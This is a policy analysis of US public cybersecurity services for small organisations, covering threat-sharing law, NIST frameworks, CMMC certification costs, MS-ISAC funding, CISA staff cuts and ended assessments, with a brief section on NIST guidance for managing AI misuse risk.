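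It is hard to judge whether the feed is worth that much, because few users have given an opinion. The auditors asked 135 participants for feedback and ten replied, all of them private. They found the feed useful and said it helped protect their systems. But they may well be the keenest users, since an organisation that ignores the feed has little reason to answer questions about it. None of the 25 federal bodies replied, even though the White House had told agencies in 2016 to take part actively.

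CISA officials told the auditors that participants could cope with the volume of indicators but had trouble picking out those relevant to their own sector. Some security equipment can hold only a limited number, so the owner has to choose, and some owners ignore unsorted data altogether. The feed has no sector-specific collections of the kind an ISAC selects for its members. CISA has since attached an "opinion score" to each indicator so that participants can filter out doubtful ones and reduce false alarms. Many commercial security products also do not fully support the feed's formats, so a participant may receive an indicator it cannot load into its own equipment.

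In 2023 CISA also shared 2,315 classified indicators with a small number of critical infrastructure partners. It closed the service that December because it had decided that the technology and staff cost more than any assumed successes justified.

### The 2015 sharing law

A company's lawyers have several reasons to object to sharing threat information. Competitors that exchange information may face an antitrust suit. A company that monitors its network or passes on data from it may face claims from the people affected, and documents it gives to the government may later become public. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies against all of these risks when they share cyber threat information with the government or each other, either directly or by other routes, such as an industry group that passes reports to the government. In return, companies must remove personal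 information.

Congress passed the law for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Inside Privacy reports that Congress restored it on 12 November, but only through 30 January 2026. It then lapsed for three days, until President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February. That renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A stopgap funding bill in September extended the law to 11 December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). As of early December, the law is in force but due to expire within days.

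Few people in Congress oppose the law itself. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups want a ten-year extension, and that the House included one in its annual defence bill but the Senate did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it comes with limits on government efforts to restrict speech online. He objects to past conduct by the agency CISA, which has the same initials as the law.

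The lapses offer a rough test of how much the protection matters. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share threat intelligence, says he has not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share, or from sharing more. That would hurt newcomers most, including start-ups. This is one person's impression, and the test is weak because the longer lapse lasted only six weeks and companies could reasonably expect Congress to renew the law.

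Legal protection does not seem to be enough by itself, since about two-thirds of the feed's participants left between 2020 and 2024, while the law was in force throughout. The law reduces the drawbacks of reporting, but in the example of the 100 members, the sender would gain nothing from a report even if it had no drawbacks.

Congress could instead make reporting compulsory. A 2022 law requires some organisations to tell the government about cyber incidents and ransom payments, but the rule that would put it into effect missed its October 2025 deadline and was still under White House review in November 2026. The Congressional Research Service raises the option of also requiring large collectors of threat data, such as security firms and cloud providers, to share it under the 2015 law. That would put the duty on companies that see many attacks and can report them cheaply, and would exempt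 most small firms.

The law's definitions also date from before generative AI. Bureaucracy Times reports that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, saw uncertainty about liability as a major reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could be read to cover much of what AI requires, but would still add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs.

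### ANCHOR-CI

Companies also share threat information by talking, and from 2006 the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let them do so privately with federal agencies. The Trump administration abolished the council in March 2025. Several industry representatives later said their sectors had stopped raising some sensitive subjects with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive.

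In mid-2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. CISA manages it and approves its members. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* describes four kinds of council, covering single sectors, threats that cross sectors, industries and regions. The department exempted them, as it had their predecessor, from the law that normally opens federal advisory meetings to the public.

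The Department of Homeland Security's new threat-sharing system did not carry over the old council's liability protections. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, industry valued these protections most in the old arrangement because they let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, wants the government to address the legal risks that keep companies from sharing information. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC was also concerned about the missing protections, and about the new system's two-year terms, which the department can renew indefinitely but could also let expire.

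The department requires each council to include organisations of different sizes, so a small firm could get a seat. While the 2015 sharing law lasts, it would protect the firm when it passes on a malicious address, but it might not cover a frank account of how the attacker got in. A large company can send a lawyer to the meeting to judge what the law covers, while a small one would probably say less.

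## Do small firms use free security frameworks?

Firms can use NIST's free security guidance without enrolling, and federal agencies have mostly failed to find out how many use it. The clearest evidence about small firms comes from military suppliers, many of which have had to meet a NIST standard since the end of 2017. In 2019 auditors found that suppliers were not meeting it consistently. The Defense Department then tried to make them prove that they met the standard, but has since suspended much of that effort because of the cost to small firms.

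### What the Cybersecurity Framework contains

The framework began with an early 2013 executive order on critical infrastructure security. According to Insurance Journal (2022), NIST issued the first version a year later. NIST developed both that version and version 2.0 with industry, through public workshops and drafts open to comment. NIST's comparison table for version 2.0 lists one outcome that was in the public draft but not in the final text.

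An outcome is a result that an organisation should reach, such as having tested backups of its data. Version 2.0, which NIST (2024) published that February, sorts 106 outcomes into 22 categories and the categories into six functions. Govern covers who decides on cyber risk and by what policy. Identify covers knowing which systems and data the organisation has and what threatens them, and Protect covers precautions such as limiting access. Detect, Respond and Recover are about noticing an attack, containing it and getting back to work.

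An organisation applies the framework by writing two profiles, a current one listing the outcomes it already achieves and a target one listing those it wants to achieve. The difference between them becomes a to-do list. The framework also has four tiers for describing how thoroughly an organisation manages risk, from Partial (dealing with problems as they come up) to Adaptive (continually adjusting as threats change). Firms choose their own tier, and NIST does not check their choice.

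Version 2.0 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework was the first major revision since 2014, according to SaltyCloud's *NIST CSF 2.0* (2026), a software vendor's guide. The revision added the Govern function and extended the framework from critical infrastructure to any organisation, in NIST's words "regardless of its size, sector, or maturity". The framework lists outcomes and links to documents that describe possible ways to reach them, but does not prescribe a method. A hospital and a bakery can therefore use the same list, but each must do most of the work of deciding how to achieve the outcomes.

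### One outcome in a ten-person firm

One outcome in the Protect function is that the organisation creates, protects, maintains and tests backups of its data. The owner of a ten-person machine shop that makes aircraft brackets would probably agree, but would still have to decide which data matter (certainly the drawings and accounts, perhaps also the settings on the cutting machines), how much lost work the shop could tolerate, and how long to keep old copies. At least one copy should be out of reach of the office network, because ransomware often encrypts any backups it can find.

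The shop also has to buy tools and assign someone to manage them. Suppose it pays $10 a month per person for a cloud backup service, or $1,200 a year, and the office manager spends four hours a month checking that the backups exist and can be restored. At the $56.40 an hour that California's economists assumed, the manager's time costs about $2,700 a year, more than twice the price of the service.

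That is one outcome of 106. If each averaged ten hours of work a year, the framework would take 1,060 hours, about half of a full-time job. NIST does not expect every firm to pursue every outcome, and the shop can leave some out of its target profile. But choosing which to leave out takes judgement that the owner was hoping to get from the framework.

*NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, an online reference for practitioners, lists quick-start guides for smaller businesses, risk managers and workforce planners. The small-business guide is for firms with modest security plans or none. It gives a few actions and questions for each of the framework's six functions, and an owner can read it in a lunch break. This greatly reduces the reading, but the firm still has to choose a backup service and test it.

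Download counts would not show whether the guide has changed what small firms do. The federal audits of the framework's uptake described below can't show this either, because they predate the guide.

### What auditors found about uptake

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has examined uptake in several reports with the main title *Critical Infrastructure Protection*. An early one found that the Department of Homeland Security had set up a voluntary programme to promote the framework but had no way to measure its success.

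GAO reported that 12 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors had guidance on using the framework by 2018. But FedScoop's *Agencies need to better track adoption of cyber framework in critical infrastructure* notes that neither the agencies nor the industry councils had tracked adoption, because it was voluntary. GAO recommended that each lead agency find out how widely its sectors had adopted the framework. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that two of the nine lead agencies had developed methods for doing so and two more had started. In 2022, eight years after the framework came out, GAO found that the agencies still had not determined adoption for most sectors.

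FedScoop also lists four obstacles to adoption that GAO identified: limited resources, lack of necessary knowledge, conflicting regulations, and other priorities. The first two put a firm below the security poverty line, whereas a large bank is more likely to complain mainly that it already answers to several regulators.

Even complete sector figures would show little about small firms, because they would count a two-doctor clinic together with a hospital chain. Adoption is also hard to define when each firm can choose its own outcomes and tier. CISA's Cyber Hygiene scanning was easier to measure because the scanner counts flaws without firms having to report them. To measure use of a framework, a government would need to survey a sample of firms, record their headcount, and ask about specific practices, such as when they last restored a file from backup. The survey would cost little compared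 with writing the framework.

### When free guidance became compulsory

The Defense Department went further than promoting NIST's work. It told suppliers that hold controlled unclassified information to meet the 110 security requirements in another free NIST document, Special Publication 800-171, by 31 December 2017. This information is sensitive government data, such as some technical drawings. Suppliers that hold only routine contract information had to meet 15 basic requirements.

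For years the Department of Defense mostly relied on contractors to grade themselves. Under a 2020 rule, they filed their scores in a government database, with 110 as the maximum. By October 2024 the department's own assessors had examined only 357 companies, according to its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). That is roughly 1% of the more than 31,000 companies that win contracts with the requirement each year.

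GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in 2019 the department's inspector general found contractors were not implementing the requirements consistently. The department announced CMMC the same year to replace self-attestation with something it could verify. In theory, the case for this change is strong because a supplier gains by reporting a high score, the department can seldom tell whether the score is true, and soldiers may be harmed if a rival state steals the drawings.

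The 2019 finding shows that self-attestation failed when almost nobody checked, but not that suppliers need an outside assessor. The department could instead have inspected more companies at random, or relied more on the False Claims Act, which penalises companies for making false claims to get federal money. BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality* warns contractors that misrepresenting their status could expose them to liability under that law.

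### What certification would cost

CMMC has three levels. Level 1 requires an annual self-assessment against the 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements. Some Level 2 contracts require a self-assessment every three years, while those involving defence-related information require a paid outside assessor. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, which government assessors check. The department's estimates for the first two levels are below.

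| Assessment | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessed, per year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2, self-assessed, over three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2, outside assessor, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |

At Level 1, the small firm pays 48% more than the large one to check the same 15 items, because the department assumed that a small firm would hire an outside IT provider at $260.28 an hour while a larger one would use its own staff at under $100. At Level 2 with an outside assessor, the small firm pays 89% as much as the larger one. That annual cost is about 1.7% of revenue for a machine shop with $2 million in revenue, but about 0.004% for a contractor with $1 billion. This difference is the fixed-cost problem behind the idea of a regulatory moat.

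These estimates cover only the cost of checking compliance. The department left out the cost of meeting the requirements at Levels 1 and 2 because contractors were already supposed to have met them. But CMMC was created because many had not, and a firm that had never properly secured its network would have to pay for that work too. The department also assumed that firms would pass the assessment on the first attempt.

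The department did offer free help. Project Spectrum, which gives small and medium-sized companies training, tools and advice on certification paperwork, had 21,535 participants in July 2025, according to GAO. The National Security Agency's free services for defence contractors, including threat intelligence and checks for network weaknesses, had about 1,600. A scheme that pairs experienced contractors with newer ones had 65 pairs.

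GAO estimates that there are about 200,000 defence suppliers, roughly three-quarters of them small. Even if every Project Spectrum participant were a small supplier, the programme would have reached about 14% of small suppliers. The National Security Agency's services reached less than 1% of all suppliers. Industry representatives told GAO that the help was generally useful, but the agency's services covered only part of some requirements. None of the three programmes covers the outside assessor's fee, the largest cost in the table.

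### The rollout and the pause

The department's first version of the scheme, in 2020, drew about 750 public comments and led to an internal review. A simpler version followed in November 2021. The programme rule took effect in December 2024 and the contract rule on 10 November 2025, when Phase I began with self-assessments. Phase II, which would have made outside assessments a condition of winning many contracts, was due a year later.

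The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy had already written to the department about these complaints after the department proposed the rule in December 2023, according to the office's *DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule* (2024). However, the rule did not yet affect most small firms. It was expected to affect 1,104 small entities in the first year and 229,818 by the fourth, according to BDO.

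On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended Phase II of CMMC. It also suspended Phases III and IV. The department's announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), attributes the decision to "prohibitive compliance costs" and cites Small Business Administration reports that the scheme was driving innovative companies out of defence work. An internal memo, quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, also cites a severe shortage of assessors.

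The shortage was foreseeable. Only 92 organisations were authorised to carry out outside assessments by December 2025. In its 2024 rule, the department had expected 4,452 such assessments in the fourth year, or about 48 for each of the 92 organisations. That forecast appears to count only medium-sized and large companies. In March 2026, GAO criticised the department for having no documented plan in case private assessors could not keep up, and the department accepted its recommendation to make one.

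The 110 requirements still apply during the pause. The department says it will enforce them through self-assessments and selected government-led assessments. This is close to the system that the inspector general found inadequate, except that contractors now also have to affirm their compliance every year.

Opinions on the pause mostly follow financial interests. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said more than half of over 1,100 responses to a public request for comment favoured pausing and reforming the scheme. Contractors who would have to pay for certification had the most reason to respond, so this is a poor measure of whether certification worked. The assessors, who would lose business, asked how the department would now prove that suppliers follow the rules. Davies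 conceded that this was still unresolved.

Davies's better argument is that an assessment every three years records one moment while attackers' methods keep changing. CMMC also did not cover protecting production-line machinery, although a stopped factory may hurt the military more than a stolen file. However, Katie Arrington, who previously held Davies's post, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026) that this is no time to loosen the standard. Two industry surveys described in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) give her position some support, but the companies behind them, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell compliance products and services to contractors.

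The reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Phase II was still on hold when the security firm Hive Systems analysed 997 of the RFI responses for *CMMC Pause*.

### NIST's guidance for AI developers

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, resembles its Cybersecurity Framework and has four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It covers AI risk in general, from unfair lending decisions to unsafe vehicles. The advice on biological misuse is in a companion document, the Generative AI Profile, which NIST finalized in July 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

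The profile lists 12 risks, including that a model could give people easier access to information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It suggests just over 200 actions across all 12, so a developer worried mainly about biology has to pick out the relevant ones. The profile notes that, in the studies then available, language models had helped little more than a search engine with planning a biological attack. Models' scores on SecureBio's index have risen since, so developers should not rely on that passage.

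The second document, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, second public draft, 2025), is more specific. It covers large general-purpose models that could be used for harm as well as good. For biological misuse, a developer following it would first describe who might misuse the model and how, such as a lone person with a biology degree trying to grow a pathogen. Before training, the developer would estimate how much the new model could increase that person's ability to do so. Later, the developer would test the model with red teams, protect its parameters against theft, decide whether the safeguards justify release, and monitor for misuse afterwards. The second draft includes an appendix on chemical and biological risks.

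NIST took comments on that draft until 15 March 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The guidelines were apparently still a draft in March 2026, when Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) calling them a draft that was still active as of August 2025.

The draft may suit small developers poorly. TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as aimed mainly at the "initial developer", the company that trains the original model, with some guidance for others in the supply chain. A start-up that adapts someone else's model and publishes the new weights cannot see how people use the copies they download, so it cannot carry out much of the monitoring step.

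The steps also require a lot of staff time and expertise. The Defense Department estimated that a larger defence contractor would need about 416 hours to prepare, conduct and report a Level 2 self-assessment against 110 written requirements, all of which an IT specialist can understand. AI 800-1 requires more judgement, because someone has to decide whether an answer about growing a virus would help an attacker or only repeats a textbook. A start-up without a biologist would have to hire one, or find one to advise it for free, before it could finish the first step.

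## What happened when public funding and staff were cut?

In 2025 and 2026, the US government stopped funding the Multi-State ISAC, reduced CISA's staff by about a third and ended six free assessments. Services that ran on software or published documents mostly continued, while those that needed people to visit, advise or answer the phone shrank or closed.

### The Multi-State ISAC starts charging

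State and local governments had belonged to the centre for free since federal support began in 2005. According to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the nonprofit that runs the centre, the federal government withdrew that support in two steps. On 6 March 2025 it cancelled ten categories of work, including threat analysis, help after an attack, training and signing up new members. It kept paying for other services, such as network sensors and a tool that blocks malicious websites, until 30 September. CIS paid for the cancelled work itself for those seven months and then began charging fees.

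Accounts of the loss give either $10 million or $27 million. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* describes a $10 million partnership. The $10 million is probably the yearly cost of the work cancelled in March, and the $27 million a full year of federal support. This fits CIS's own spending on the centre in 2025, which was about $1 million a month, or $12 million over a full year.

CISA called the end of the agreement "planned" and presented it as a change to direct support. Its announcement lists grants, Cyber Hygiene scanning, phishing tests and regional advisers as alternatives, but includes no assessment of how well the centre had worked. The grants were larger than the centre's budget. In *Oversight Hearing*, CISA's then acting director, Gottumukkala (2026), testified that the Department of Homeland Security offered $91.7 million to states and territories and $12.1 million to tribal governments.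 But an analysis of a new ransomware gang costs about the same to write for one state as for fifty, so if each state buys its own, the states together will pay for the same work many times.

On the day federal funding ended, the centre had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. About eight months later it had 5,618, a fall of 70%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some 21 states, two territories and roughly 2,700 local bodies had joined individually. The other 2,895 belonged because their state had bought a membership covering all its local governments, so more than half of the 5,618 members paid no fee themselves.

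Many of those that left had little choice because states had already passed their budgets for the year before the fees were introduced. Washington State had a deficit and dropped out, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost access. Virginia kept a smaller agreement. Connecticut found the money but could not promise to do so again.

Kentucky gave a different reason. After reviewing its own cybersecurity programmes, it decided that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment". That is one state's opinion, but free services are rarely judged this way, because nobody has to decide whether they are worth the price. Some of the 18,574 members had probably forgotten they had joined. When CIS began removing members that had neither paid nor cancelled, it started with those that used few of its services. The number of organisations that lost something they relied on is therefore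 smaller than the fall in membership, though nobody knows by how much.

Public provision is meant to help the smallest governments. The centre had 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million, and 254 of them (16%) had a free or discounted membership. In February, Route Fifty reported that any body of that size could apply for a free first year. Either most of the small members could afford the fee, or most did not know about the waiver. The 16% also excludes small governments that left because they could not pay.

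The June count may also make the new model look more successful than it is. Organisations that registered before September 2025 received 18 months of membership for the price of 12, so many early members will not have to pay to renew until about the start of 2027. The hardship waiver covers only the first year.

### What the centre can still see

John Gilligan, who runs CIS, told Cybersecurity Dive that the centre gets "as good quality threat information as we have in the past". It still collects data from about 400,000 computers with monitoring software, nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors and thousands of users of its website-blocking service, and all three sources had shrunk only slightly. Gilligan has an interest in saying this because CIS sells memberships, but the claim is plausible. If 70% of members could leave with so little loss of data, most of them were reading threat information rather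 than contributing it, as the free-rider problem in threat sharing would predict.

But some of that data still depended on federal money. CIS had promised that users of the federally funded monitoring software could keep it at no extra charge until 30 September 2026 if they bought a membership, but it could not guarantee anything after that. The early-summer figures therefore date from before the last of the centre's federal support was due to run out. Even if the total volume of data holds up, the centre may also see less of what happens to small towns, because they are probably over-represented among those that left.

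Non-members can still use some of the centre's work. CIS keeps its guides to secure computer settings free, publishes finished threat reports about two weeks after members receive them, and typically posts its advisories on urgent problems within 72 hours of emailing them to members. A two-week-old report is useful for learning how a criminal group works, but much less useful to a school district that the group is attacking today.

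CIS also cut staff at the centre and automated some of their work. New members now take a self-guided tour of a website instead of being welcomed by a person. A free tier called MS-ISAC Connect is meant to let any government body attend events and stay in touch with its peers, but CIS was still working out the details in February. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill that would require the government to resume funding the centre.

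### CISA loses a third of its people

CISA's workforce shrank over the same period. Nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of the total, had left or lost their jobs since January 2025, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). By February 2026 the agency employed 2,341 people.

It is hard to tell whether the government intends to reverse the cuts. Nick Andersen, who became CISA's acting director that month, planned to hire 300 people, but the president's budget for 2027 proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions and cutting over $700 million. CISA had about 1,000 vacancies in March, so the budget might mostly abolish empty posts rather than dismiss people, though that would still make most of the staff losses permanent.

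Some of the staff who left had done outreach to small organisations. Axios' *CISA cuts risk exposing small businesses to cyber threats* gives an example of this work. When ransomware gangs were exploiting a flaw in VMware Horizon, a program for remote working, to get into local governments, CISA alerted exposed organisations hours before the attackers reached them. An executive at a security firm told Axios that the trust an employee has built is lost when they leave, and that replacing such a person takes a lot of work. The executives Axios interviewed also conceded that CISA's outreach to small firms was still a work in progress. They all work for the technology and security industry, which has an interest in federal cybersecurity spending, though some might also gain customers if the free help disappears.

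CISA's ransomware warnings show how much a service can depend on one person. About half of the owners who received these calls and emails acted on them. David Stern, whom Greig describes as the driving force behind the initiative, has since left the agency. It is unknown whether the calls have become rarer or less effective.

Industry leaders and state and local officials told one senator that CISA had become less responsive and that staff turnover had disrupted its services. In August 2026 House Democrats asked GAO to investigate the effects of the cuts. The next month three senior House Democrats introduced a bill that would make CISA assess its own workforce, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). Several state officials had already said they would have to become more self-reliant, according to StateScoop's *CISA says it’s not abandoning the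 states. Cyber officials aren’t so sure*.

### Six free assessments end

On 25 August 2026 a senior CISA official told field staff to stop carrying out six kinds of free assessment, according to Cybersecurity Dive. All six worked in much the same way. A regional adviser met the people who ran a water plant, hospital or other infrastructure, asked them a long series of questions, and entered the answers into CISA's open-source Cyber Security Evaluation Tool. The tool then produced a report recommending improvements.

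The assessments differed in what they asked about:

| Assessment | What the user learned |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Review | Whether it could keep providing its service in a crisis |
| External Dependencies Management Assessment | How well it managed the risks from its suppliers |
| Cyber Infrastructure Survey | Whether it had the right security controls in several areas |
| Ransomware Risk Assessment | Whether it could contain an infection and keep working during the response |
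| Incident Management Review | How well it could detect, analyse and contain an intrusion |

The sixth was a survey called Cyber Resilience Essentials. Scanning cannot detect, for instance, that the only engineer at a water utility who knows how to run the pumps by hand is about to retire. An adviser might find that out in ten minutes by asking who would run the pumps without the network.

Chris Butera, a senior official in CISA's Cybersecurity Division, said the agency was retiring "legacy questionnaire assessments" to reduce redundancy for itself and for the organisations that requested them. CISA now directs those organisations to the questionnaire for its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, which Butera said has the same objectives and would make it easier to compare organisations across the country. His argument has some merit, since five or six overlapping questionnaires would burden a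 small utility and a single one produces tidier data.

Critics reply that the two kinds of questionnaire do different jobs. Jeff Greene, who used to lead the Cybersecurity Division, said the old assessments measured where an organisation stood, while the performance goals help it decide where to focus. A person familiar with the decision told Cybersecurity Dive that the goals only identify areas to examine with more advanced assessments, which CISA has just ended. The same person attributed the decision partly to an internal dispute, in which the division that developed the tool and processed its data no longer wanted the work, while another division used the tool in the field. The source is anonymous and clearly sides with the field staff, so this account may be incomplete.

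CISA judged that the assessments cost more than they were worth, and its critics judged the opposite. Neither side has made its evidence public, and neither gave figures showing how many organisations used the assessments or whether those that did suffered fewer break-ins.

Operators that cannot buy a substitute lose the most. Michael Daniel said it was unclear who could offer a similar service at a price they could afford. Denis Calderone, an executive at the security firm Suzu Labs, apologised to the organisations with small budgets that his firm had recently sent to the free programmes (Alger, 2026, *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*).

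The service has ended, but some of its software still works. CISA disabled the six assessments in the newest version of its tool, but anyone may still run them in older versions. An organisation with a capable IT manager can therefore still get a report, though it will have no adviser to explain the results. The questions will also become outdated, because nobody at CISA is updating them.

### Replacing the assessments

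Jason Healey, who writes on market failure in cybersecurity, responded to the decision in November 2026. In *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments*, Healey (2026) argues that ending the assessments leaves critical infrastructure vulnerable and that they must be replaced with something better rather than restored.

The market failures that Healey and colleagues described earlier help explain why one might want a replacement instead, since a free assessment addresses only the lack of information. A better service might follow each assessment with a grant or a return visit and record whether the operator fixed anything. CISA could then have used evidence to show whether the service was valuable.

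CISA may still change its mind. On 26 October 2026 it published a ten-page strategy, *CISA 2030*, which commits it to begin reviewing its core services within 60 days (by Christmas), make changes over the following 180 days (into mid-2027) and report on progress after a year. Starks (2026), who reports this timetable in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*, finds that the strategy largely reaffirms what CISA already does.

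In its strategy, CISA also promises to equip advisers in its ten regional offices, according to *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (Pogorelec, 2026). Two months earlier, the agency had told those offices to stop using their main tools for helping people. The review may give them new tools.

The federal government still offers some free help. The day after the strategy came out, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* (Geller, 2026) reported a new White House pilot for some of the country's most vulnerable infrastructure operators. A programme for one kind of user costs less than one open to everyone and is easier to defend in a budget hearing.

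### A test during the funding lapse

Funding for the Department of Homeland Security, and so for CISA, lapsed on 14 February 2026 because of a dispute in Congress over immigration enforcement, and it had not been restored two months later. CISA kept 888 of its 2,341 employees (38%) working without pay. The law allowed them to do little beyond protecting life and property.

During the DHS shutdown, CISA kept its list of known exploited vulnerabilities online, its operations centre open around the clock, and its shared services running. In *CISA Navigates DHS Shutdown With Reduced Staff*, SecurityWeek expected updates to the list to slow, because analysts must confirm that attackers are using each flaw before adding it.

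It is less clear whether Cyber Hygiene scanning stopped. Three days before the lapse, acting director Madhu Gottumukkala told a House subcommittee, "We will not be able to do proactive vulnerability scanning", as quoted in The Record's *Interim CISA chief*. Gottumukkala's written testimony for the same hearing warned of delays to security assessments but did not mention scanning. By 25 March, Andersen had taken over and reported that many proactive services were "paused or significantly scaled back", and that assessments, training and exercises had fallen behind (testimony in *Funding Lapse and Security Gaps*, McNeill, 2026). Andersen did not say whether the scans were among the affected services. An automated scanner can run with few people, so scanning may well have continued for existing users while new applicants waited.

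Outreach fared worse. Nextgov's *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown* (2026) reports that Andersen told a House hearing in April that CISA could not do many of its usual preparatory activities or much of its normal outreach. The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations* reports that six members of a team that hunts for intruders and responds to attacks resigned in one day during the shutdown. Andersen expected the episode to make recruitment harder for a long time.

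The government had already shut down for 43 days the previous autumn. By 25 March the Coast Guard, which is part of the same department, had gone without funding for 85 of the previous 176 days. A free service that depends on annual appropriations can stop even if nobody decides to end it.

### Vulnerability records

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, one of the most widely used public goods in cybersecurity, maintains a list that gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that a software maker, a scanning company and a hospital can be sure they mean the same flaw. CISA's list of exploited flaws uses these numbers. CISA pays for the CVE programme, and the nonprofit MITRE runs it.

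The CVE list of software flaws costs little to share, but its funding was still not secure. In April 2025, CISA extended MITRE's contract to run the list only hours before it was due to expire. If it had lapsed, large security companies could have relied on their own records for a while. But they might eventually have numbered new flaws differently, and a small firm that relied on free tools would have had no easy way to reconcile the lists.

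The other weakness is that each entry takes human labour. NIST runs a database that enriches CVE records by adding details such as a severity score and the affected products. In 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record and began choosing which ones to work on. The number of records is surging and people have to do much of the work on each one, so the database had a staffing problem even though its use is automated.

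In September 2026, CISA set out a plan to improve CVE data. Experts who spoke to Starks (2026) for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* were sceptical. The plan did not deal with the identifiers that let software match a flaw to a particular product, and CISA had not released the baseline measurements needed to show whether the data improved.

### Britain's Web Check and Mail Check

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also withdrew two free automated tools, but for another reason. Web Check looked for common faults in an organisation's websites, and Mail Check examined the email settings that help stop forged messages. The centre pointed to commercial products that could do the same work.

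That is a better reason than redundancy if the products are cheap enough for the people who used the free version. Products that check email settings probably are, because the settings are public and a simple program can read them. The argument would be much weaker for a service like CISA's assessments, where most of the cost is an experienced person's time, which no company can bring close to zero. The British decision also shows that automation does not guarantee a service will last, because automation that makes a service cheap to keep also makes it cheap for others to replace.

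When a government retires a tool because a commercial substitute exists, the tool's former users may not buy the substitute, especially if they are organisations below the security poverty line. The government could check a year later how many had bought one.

### One payer or several

How services failed depended partly on how many payers they had. One federal decision removed the support behind all 18,574 members of the Multi-State ISAC, and the CVE programme nearly shut down over one contract. The Multi-State ISAC now has thousands of payers, so no single payer can do as much damage. When Washington State left, the centre lost nearly 500 local bodies, but the remaining members were barely affected.

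Spreading the cost among members has drawbacks, which fall mostly on small organisations. The centre's funding is probably more secure than it was in 2024, but it serves less than a third as many members. Statewide membership is a compromise between federal funding and individual membership fees. It covers small towns without charging them, but they depend on their state's budget much as they once depended on the federal one.

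It also mattered who ran the service. CIS is a nonprofit with other sources of money, so it could keep the cancelled work going for seven months while it designed a fee. CISA could not do the same in February 2026 because federal law forbids agencies from spending money that Congress has not appropriated. But an independent operator cannot replace a lost grant forever, and Gilligan would not say how long the remaining subsidies would last.

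## How does biological hazard differ from cyber risk?

A water utility that signs up for free network scanning mainly protects itself, while an AI developer that installs a biosecurity safeguard mainly protects other people. This is the most important difference for public provision, because a developer may not use a free safeguard even when the country would benefit. The two risks also differ in how often attackers strike, whether anyone can fix the flaw, how far harm spreads and how much physical work an attack takes, though several of these differences are smaller than they seem.

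### Who bears the loss

When ransomware locks a company's files, the company bears most of the loss through lost sales, repairs and perhaps a ransom, so it has good reason to accept free help. By contrast, a developer whose model helped to start an epidemic would bear very little of the loss. A court could do little to change this, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A start-up worth $10 million could cover at most 0.1% of a $10 billion loss.

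Cyberattacks hurt bystanders too, as the Mirai botnet did. SecureBio says AI can now find weaknesses in the software that runs infrastructure such as power grids, financial networks and hospital systems. A hospital with poor security endangers its patients as well as its budget, so in this respect it is more like the AI developer than a small factory is.

### How often attackers strike

In 2026 CISA has added almost one flaw a day to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and defenders can learn from each one what attackers are using. They can also rehearse for attacks. *The New Bioweapons* (Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, 2024) describes how banks regularly hire experts to break into their systems, move money to unauthorised accounts and then explain how they did it.

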